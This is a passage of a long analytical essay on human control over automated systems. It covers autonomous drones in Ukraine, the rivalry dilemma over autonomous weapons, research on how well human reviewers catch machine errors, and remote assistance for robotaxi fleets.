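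Operators give up fairly little control when they use target lock. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes it as covering the last seconds of a flight. A child could still run into the road in those seconds, but much less is likely to change than during the nine hours a Harpy NG can spend looking for radars.

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and left its software to select the target there. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*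 reported that it flew in a group of about six drones and that none emitted radio traffic.

This drone apparently had no control link for jamming to cut. Fear of jamming may explain why Russia sent it without one, but Russia still chose to attack a petrol station in a city with a weapon it could not call back. The drone never reached its target, so the software's choice of target did not kill these people. A pilot might have steered around the building or abandoned the attack. But people had already decided to attack the petrol station, so human control would not necessarily have protected anyone there.

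It is hard to tell how often either side uses drones like this. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield has a person in the loop. But Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said Ukraine can launch hundreds of drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them to the targets they find (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Tom's Hardware reported that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Zhluktenko may be describing normal practice, while the others may be describing what the drones can do.

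Armies can also defend the link between operator and drone. Russia has a jammer that disrupts Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, but its strong signal makes it a prominent target. After one Ukrainian crew destroyed a jammer, its drones "flew without problems", the commander said in Daily Sabah's *Russian jammers target Musk's Starlink to blunt Ukraine drones*. Ukrainian and Russian pilots have also moved their video to frequencies that are harder to jam. The analyst Thomas Withington told The Kyiv Independent that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary. Armies therefore can't guarantee a link or expect a jammer to work forever.

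### Too many machines

Russia can launch hundreds of drones on a night of its choosing. Ukraine has a smaller army and can't keep enough pilots on duty everywhere for the largest possible raid. Its defence ministry says developers have automated up to 95 per cent of the interception process. The operator picks the target and the system does the rest, according to 24tv.ua's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*. One person can therefore handle more interceptors.

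This is a strong reason to automate flying, but a weaker one to automate the choice of target. Suppose 300 drones arrive in an hour and a pilot needs 15 minutes to intercept each one. That is 75 hours of work, so the defenders need at least 75 pilots. If software does the flying and a person spends 20 seconds choosing each target, the same raid takes 100 minutes of human work. Two people could barely keep up if the drones arrived at a steady rate, and ten could handle some arriving close together. Twenty seconds may allow only a quick look, but armies could assign more people so that each target gets a longer one.

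The number of machines per person is a choice, though some organisations have better options than others. Ukraine cannot easily find thousands more soldiers, while a robotaxi company that is short of remote staff can hire more people or run fewer cars, although either would cost it money.

### The rivalry argument

Two countries may both prefer a world in which people control all weapons. But each may fear that if it alone keeps its weapons under human control, its rival's faster weapons will defeat it. The table gives illustrative scores for how good each outcome might be for one of the countries. Its rival has the same preferences.

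| | Rival holds back | Rival uses autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country uses autonomous weapons | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, but each has reason to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and using autonomous weapons is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If holding back alone meant a disastrous defeat, with a score of −10 instead of 0, a country would have to be more than 92 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too.

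Verification could help in two ways. If inspectors can show that the rival is keeping its promise, *p* rises. If they can catch cheating early, a country that has held back alone has time to respond, so that outcome is less bad. Raising the score for that outcome from 0 to 1 lowers the *p* the country needs from two-thirds to one-half.

But a country might most want to be the only one with autonomous weapons. If that outcome were worth 5 instead of 3, it would do better by using them whatever its rival did. Verification would then have to come with a penalty, such as the rival building the same weapons in response.

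Autonomy is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person to choose its target may look identical to one that does not. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics computer with versions starting at $249. Investigators could read the Russian drone's targeting code because it was unencrypted, but an army that expected inspections could easily encrypt its code.

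States could instead agree on rules that are easier to check, such as a limit on how long a weapon can stay in the air. They could also require weapons to record who chose each target and when, and let investigators see the records after a suspicious strike. States could still cheat, but they need only enough confidence in each other's compliance to make restraint worthwhile.

The dilemma is also less severe if autonomous weapons give less of an advantage than people fear. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. One reason, according to an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, is that a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and threaten its own side or civilians. The Patriot shootings show that this danger is real. A country can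 also defend itself without copying its rival's weapons. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, plastic sheeting now surrounds propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software.

After the July strike, Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* warned that armies may find it increasingly hard to take targeting decisions back from software. The history of anti-personnel mines offers some support both for and against this view. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning the mines, although armies had used them for decades. But in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Rivalry makes restraint hard to sustain but not impossible, and calls to slow AI development face a similar dilemma.

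### How much is unavoidable?

Even when physics prevents a person from controlling a machine at the moment it acts, people can still decide in advance what it should do if nobody answers in time. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle 15 seconds from a residential area. The drone asks an operator to authorise a strike, gets no answer, and fires with one second left, killing six civilians.

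Like Just Security, Trabucco looks beyond the operator to the designers and planners. Somebody decided that the drone could fire without an answer. If it had needed approval, the same delay would have let the vehicle escape. An army might regret losing the target, but it could have chosen to accept that loss.

People can also keep some control by narrowing the operating domain. Trabucco suggests that autonomous weapons pose less risk to civilians across most of the sea, or in uninhabited deserts and forests. In other cases people can slow the machine down, since halving a vehicle's speed doubles the time it takes to reach an obstacle. If none of these measures is enough, they can choose not to deploy it.

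McDermid concludes from options like these that human control is "always possible", but this is true only if approving a machine in advance counts as control. The people who set Patriot's criteria could have made the launch less likely, but they could not have saved the Tornado once the missile was in the air.

Each option has drawbacks, and sometimes they are too serious to accept. A navy that refused to use automatic guns could lose a ship and its crew. The claim that reduced control is unavoidable therefore usually depends on an unstated condition, such as that the ship must sail within range of enemy missiles. That condition may be reasonable for a navy at war, and the gun mainly endangers missiles. The condition that Russia had to attack a petrol station in a city with a drone it could not recall is much harder to defend.

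The five claims can be sorted by what stands in the way of human control.

| Claim | Main obstacle | What people can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events move too fast | Physical, if harm is seconds away; otherwise often engineering | How early sensors detect danger, and what happens if nobody answers |
| The machine is too far away | Physical in space; mostly engineering on Earth | Whether the machine can stop and wait |
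| The link can fail | Engineering | The quality of the link and the fallback when it fails |
| There are too many machines | Choice, within the limits of recruitment and money | How many machines to run, and which tasks to leave to people |
| Rivals will not wait | Choice, but one that depends on other countries | Agreements, verification and defences |

Speed and distance can make it impossible for a person to approve each action. Anyone who argues from jamming, the number of systems or rivalry instead has to show that the disadvantages of keeping more control would be too great.

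## Does human oversight catch the machine's mistakes?

Keeping a person in charge of a machine usually takes extra time or money. People accept this mainly because they expect that person to notice and correct the machine's mistakes. Psychologists have doubted this expectation for more than forty years, and experiments now show fairly well when a reviewer helps and when they make things worse.

### The ironies of automation

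Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem and deals mainly with industrial process plants. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble in a plant. The designer also cannot work out how to automate everything, so the operator gets the remaining tasks. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

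Taking over requires skill, knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the plant. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched for years may be out of practice, yet they take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Their knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in manual work, and that their successors would never have those skills. Operators of manual plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

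Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The most serious irony is that a company installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If the machine considers more factors and works faster, the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may have no good basis for that judgment.

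Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She did not conclude that companies should get rid of operators. If a failure would happen too fast for people to respond and no automatic response was reliable enough, she thought nobody should build the plant unless the consequences of failure were acceptable.

A later reappraisal, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It relied on published cases, so it could not determine how common the ironies were. Some of them matter less outside a control room. A clerk who reviews benefit decisions does not need to react quickly and can take an hour to read the file. But the irony of asking the weaker performer to check the stronger one also applies to the clerk.

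### Blame without control

An operator who had little chance of preventing a failure may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest operator. This differs from a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, because people blame someone who had too little control.

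One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also said the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Many headlines blamed the operators. Elish also points to the design of the control room and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

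Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but by then its angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering it had been a mistake.

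The crash closely matches Bainbridge's account. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft that they mainly monitored, and they had to take over suddenly with little understanding of what was happening. Elish adds that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so only the pilot can be said to have failed if the handover then goes badly.

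Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 also made serious mistakes, and some of the blame is probably fair. Her argument is more convincing as a claim about how people divide blame. It is also a warning about incentives, because a company that can blame its reviewer has less reason to find out whether anyone could do the reviewer's job.

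### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green thinks all three approaches fail.

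An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem, because they often use it badly. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, tend to override software by detaining defendants whom it recommends releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defines "meaningful" input. Several suggest that software should explain its recommendations, but in experiments explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

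Green's second criticism is that a reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detective.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it should first test that oversight in a laboratory with ordinary people and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would review the results before the agency could start using the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the officials who oversee it.

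This is a sensible way to treat a safeguard that often fails. But Green's evidence is a selection of studies, many of them about American courts and police, and some of it suggests that oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A judge who rejects a risk score isn't necessarily wrong, since a score for the risk of arrest leaves out other things a judge has to consider.

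Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". "Humanwashing" is their term for using such language to make a system sound safe, much as greenwashing makes a product sound clean. The remote-controlled machines that Sheridan studied had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a person and the person sent commands back. Decisions about loans or benefits have no such loop. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means telling them what is going on, so a company can use the phrase for a reviewer who sees decisions but never changes any.

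European data protection law gives companies another reason to overstate human involvement, because some of its protections apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. These are good questions, though a company that has published no evidence may still have a useful reviewer. Their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

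Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding than most of the policies that Green criticised. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, and this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human Oversight*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company Bauer Group, also lists the ability to override the output and to stop the system as requirements.

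For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, *Article 14* also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if applying it would be disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses had complained of too few standards and guidelines to follow.

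Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. Green cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the employer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. The word "effectively" could still make Article 14 strong if standards required companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

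### How a reviewer can make results worse

Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer seems to help whether they catch 90 per cent of the errors, leaving 2, or 30 per cent, leaving 14.

But reviewers also override some correct decisions. If each reviewer wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 980 correct cases, that adds about 10 errors. The better reviewer then leaves about 12 errors, still fewer than the original 20. The weaker one leaves about 24, so the company would have done better without that reviewer.

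Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

When *e* is 2 per cent and *w* is 1 per cent, the reviewer has to catch at least 49 per cent of the errors to break even. The table shows the effect of the same two reviewers on a worse machine and a better one.

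| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors left by a reviewer who catches 90% | Errors left by a reviewer who catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19 | 79 |
| 20 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |

Both reviewers improve on the worst machine but not on the best one. Even a reviewer who caught both of the best machine's errors would make its results worse, because they would still add 10 new ones.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If missing one of the machine's errors were ten times as serious as wrongly overriding it, the weaker reviewer would be worth having for the machine that makes 20 errors, because they would prevent 6 serious errors and cause 10 minor ones. Stopping a train unnecessarily causes a delay, so a railway can accept many false stops to prevent one collision. But the override can also be the serious error, as it was at Three Mile Island.

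### What happens when people and AI work together

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). They searched more than 5,000 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the 370 results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

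| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The average gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

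In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people looked for fake hotel reviews with the help of software. The software alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so people must have overruled the software more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The same researchers then used a similar set-up for identifying birds. The software was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent, and the two together reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

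Wilson and colleagues infer from these results that "improved models may actually lead to poorer outcomes", but this does not follow. In the earlier example, the weaker reviewer turns a machine's 20 errors into 24. The same reviewer would turn a better machine's 2 errors into 11. The reviewer adds errors in both cases, but the better machine still leads to fewer errors in the end.

The averages may not apply to every workplace. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or people doing small online jobs. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also strict, because an employer may not know in advance which is better. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. In those, people and AI together did slightly better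 than either alone, but there were too few experiments to draw a conclusion.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening suggests that dividing the work between software and radiologists can succeed. The trial included more than 100,000 women, and software scored the scans of about half of them. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that this method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan, with 44 per cent less reading. But the trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists improved on its results.

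### Complacency and lost skill

Parasuraman and Manzey's review finds that two related problems, complacency and automation bias, affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

Parasuraman and two colleagues demonstrated complacency in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers flew a simple simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability kept changing, the volunteers caught about four-fifths of its failures. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught only about a third. The difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. Complacency therefore depends partly on workload, and an employer who gives a reviewer several other jobs is likely to make it worse.

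Radiologists show the same tendency to defer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to classify 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the advice was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

Training people to use AI does not seem to stop them from being misled by its mistakes. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice was always right. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much worse the doctors did than they would have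 done alone.

People may also lose the skill that makes them useful reviewers. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 highly experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

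This is a worrying drop over such a short time, but it may not all be due to lost skill. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. If the drop is real, it matters most when the AI is switched off or misses something, because the patient then depends on the doctor.

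### Why people miss the same errors as the machine

Human review adds most when the reviewer and the machine make mistakes in different cases. If a machine misreads a blurred photograph, a reviewer who sees only that photograph may well misread it too. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had this problem because they checked the system's warning mostly against the system's own screen.

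Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. He is writing about AI models that check software written by other AI models, but the mathematics applies to any machine and reviewer. Let *b* be the chance that the machine makes an error in a particular case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss it. Over all cases, the share in which an error gets through is

average of (*b* × *t*) = (average *b*) × (average *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

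The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the reviewer too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard. The machine makes 18 errors in the hard cases and 2 in the 900 easy ones. The reviewer would miss half of any errors in the hard cases and a tenth of those in the easy ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
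| Machine's errors | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses an error | 10% | 50% | 14% on average |
| Errors that get through | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |

Someone who knew only the averages would expect the reviewer to catch 86 per cent of the 20 errors and miss 2.8. The reviewer actually misses 9.2, more than three times as many, and so catches only 54 per cent of the machine's errors.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two people checking a match under Article 14 might both confirm a false one because they are looking at the same poor image.

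A reviewer is not independent if they rely on the same information as the machine, or if they see its answer before forming a view, even when they have other evidence. A good reviewer therefore needs a different source of information and a chance to use it before seeing the machine's answer.

### Remedies and their effects

The simplest way to keep a reviewer independent is to make them judge the case before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. In one, from 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked these designs least. The method also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task, and it needs a rule for cases where the two answers differ. If the reviewer's answer always stands, the machine has no effect, so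 it may be better to send disagreements to a second person.

Planting errors is a way to keep reviewers alert. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and then telling the screener it was a test. The main argument for planting errors is that people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in cluttered images like those of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

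Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentions a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In the earlier formula, planted errors could raise both the catch rate and the number of wrongful overrides, so an employer has to measure both to know whether planting errors helped. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted, as airports do, should at least protect their trust in the machine.

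Planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones. In the example with hard and easy cases, randomly planted errors would give an estimated catch rate of 86 per cent, when the true rate is 54 per cent. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. A result of 1 means the reviewer and the machine fail independently. In this example it would be 46 divided by 14, or about 3.3.

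Regular practice without the machine can protect skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who took back manual control for ten minutes were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. But practice has to cover the skills most likely to fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. These results support Bainbridge's concern about thinking skills, though she may have worried too much about manual ones.

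Practising without AI could harm patients if doctors miss growths the software would have found. Practising on simulated or recorded examinations would avoid this. The Polish study does not show how much practice would be enough.

Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither of two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They think researchers should pay more attention to who does which part of the task.

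Human overseers can review fewer cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were design workshops and did not test how many mistakes participants caught, but the short time per answer supports their preference.

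Suppose the machine that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases can flag 50 doubtful cases that contain 15 of them. The weaker reviewer, who catches 30 per cent of errors, now looks only at those 50. On average, they correct 4 or 5 errors and override less than one correct decision, so about 16 errors remain, compared with 24 when the same person reviewed every case.

But this works only if the machine can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Waymo's taxi in Austin did request help with the school bus, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes are a harder problem, because a machine that fails to recognise a hazard may not request help. A company therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases in which the machine's confidence was high.

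### Experiments that would settle it

To find out whether a reviewer helps in a particular job, researchers need to compare the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. They should report separately how often reviewers catch the machine's errors and how often they override its correct decisions. The reviewers should be the people who would do the work, with their normal workload, and errors should be as rare as they are in practice.

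Showing that a human reviewer is worth having can require a large test, especially when the machine is accurate. Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. A machine that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases makes that many in about 5,000 cases, but one that is wrong in 0.2 per cent needs about 50,000.

A second experiment would vary what reviewers see. Some would get only the machine's information, and others would get an independent source, such as a second camera or a phone call to the person concerned. Within each group, half would give their own answer before seeing the machine's. This would show how much of the problem comes from relying on the same information as the machine and how much from seeing its answer first.

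Testing whether doctors lose skill when they use AI requires a longer trial. Hospitals could introduce AI at different times, in random order, and test all their doctors without it every few months. If detection fell only where doctors had been using AI, the Polish result would be much more convincing. Some of the hospitals using AI could also schedule regular practice without it, to see whether that prevented the decline.

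Experiments like these could answer the question for grading, medical scans or benefit decisions, where there are many cases and someone can usually establish the right answer. They are much less useful for rare emergencies like the one at Three Mile Island. Researchers can simulate such emergencies, but operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike those on an ordinary night shift.

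## Can a few people supervise many vehicles from a distance?

A robotaxi company's remote staff usually respond to a car's request for help within seconds, and the next request may come from a car in another city. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That seems to be enough on ordinary days. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the staff fell behind on requests, and cars stood waiting at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

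### How a request works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Motional, one of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in February 2026, described a typical request in a letter that Markey's office published with Interiano's.

1. The car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, and comes to a safe stop.
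2. It contacts Motional's centre in Las Vegas, shows the agent its surroundings and proposes a plan.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.
4. The software checks the road again before acting and stays put if something is in the way.

If none of this works, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

In Waymo's version, the car may still be moving when it sends a request, and it keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits. The request goes to an agent certified for that type of question, which may be as simple as whether the car is clean. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. It also gave an example of the software checking an agent's advice, in which the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross.

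Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from elsewhere. Tesla permits it as a last resort, and staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. They cannot then drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

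Aurora does not allow remote driving of its trucks. Interiano points out that if Aurora's own staff cannot steer a truck remotely, an attacker cannot either. A company that allows remote driving can clear a blocked road sooner, but it has to protect the driving controls from intruders.

### How much the delay matters

Waymo says a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it travels

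13.9 × (0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 7 metres

between the moment its camera records a hazard and the moment a remote command arrives, even if the person reacts instantly. If the person takes a second to react, the car travels about 21 metres before it starts to brake. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would use up 14. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, the half-second costs only about 2 metres, so the speed limit makes good sense. (Tesla has not published its own delay.)

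For remote assistance, signal delay matters much less than the time the person takes to think. If an agent needs 10 seconds to study a picture and answer, the signals add only half a second, but a car that kept moving at 50 km/h would travel nearly 150 metres in that time. The car therefore has to slow down or stop, or check that the advice still makes sense before following it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures from the companies.

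| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The figures are less alarming than Markey's staff suggest. The staff call the variation a serious risk and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of the companies in the table do only remote assistance, and they say that avoiding collisions is the car's job. The staff accept that nobody has found a dangerous threshold for remote assistance.

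Markey and Waymo also disagree about whether it matters that some staff are far away. Waymo argues that a signal's route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two American locations are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's staff reply that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Both have a point. Distance alone accounts for at least 55 milliseconds of the 250-millisecond overseas delay, because the Philippines is roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco and light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. Equipment and indirect routes presumably account for most of the rest.

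### What the companies withheld

Markey is a critic of the industry, and his report uses words like "stunning" and "risky", but the companies' letters support his main finding that none of the seven said how often its remote staff intervene. Tesla did not address the question in its letter. Aurora said the frequency "varies", and May Mobility called its figures confidential and said that different companies' numbers would not be comparable. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. That is encouraging, but the percentages don't show how many requests there were.

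Waymo said its request rate per mile had fallen but that the rate was a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not relevant to how well the software drives. This is partly right, because a car that requests help often may just be cautious. But the rate still matters because it determines how many staff a fleet needs.

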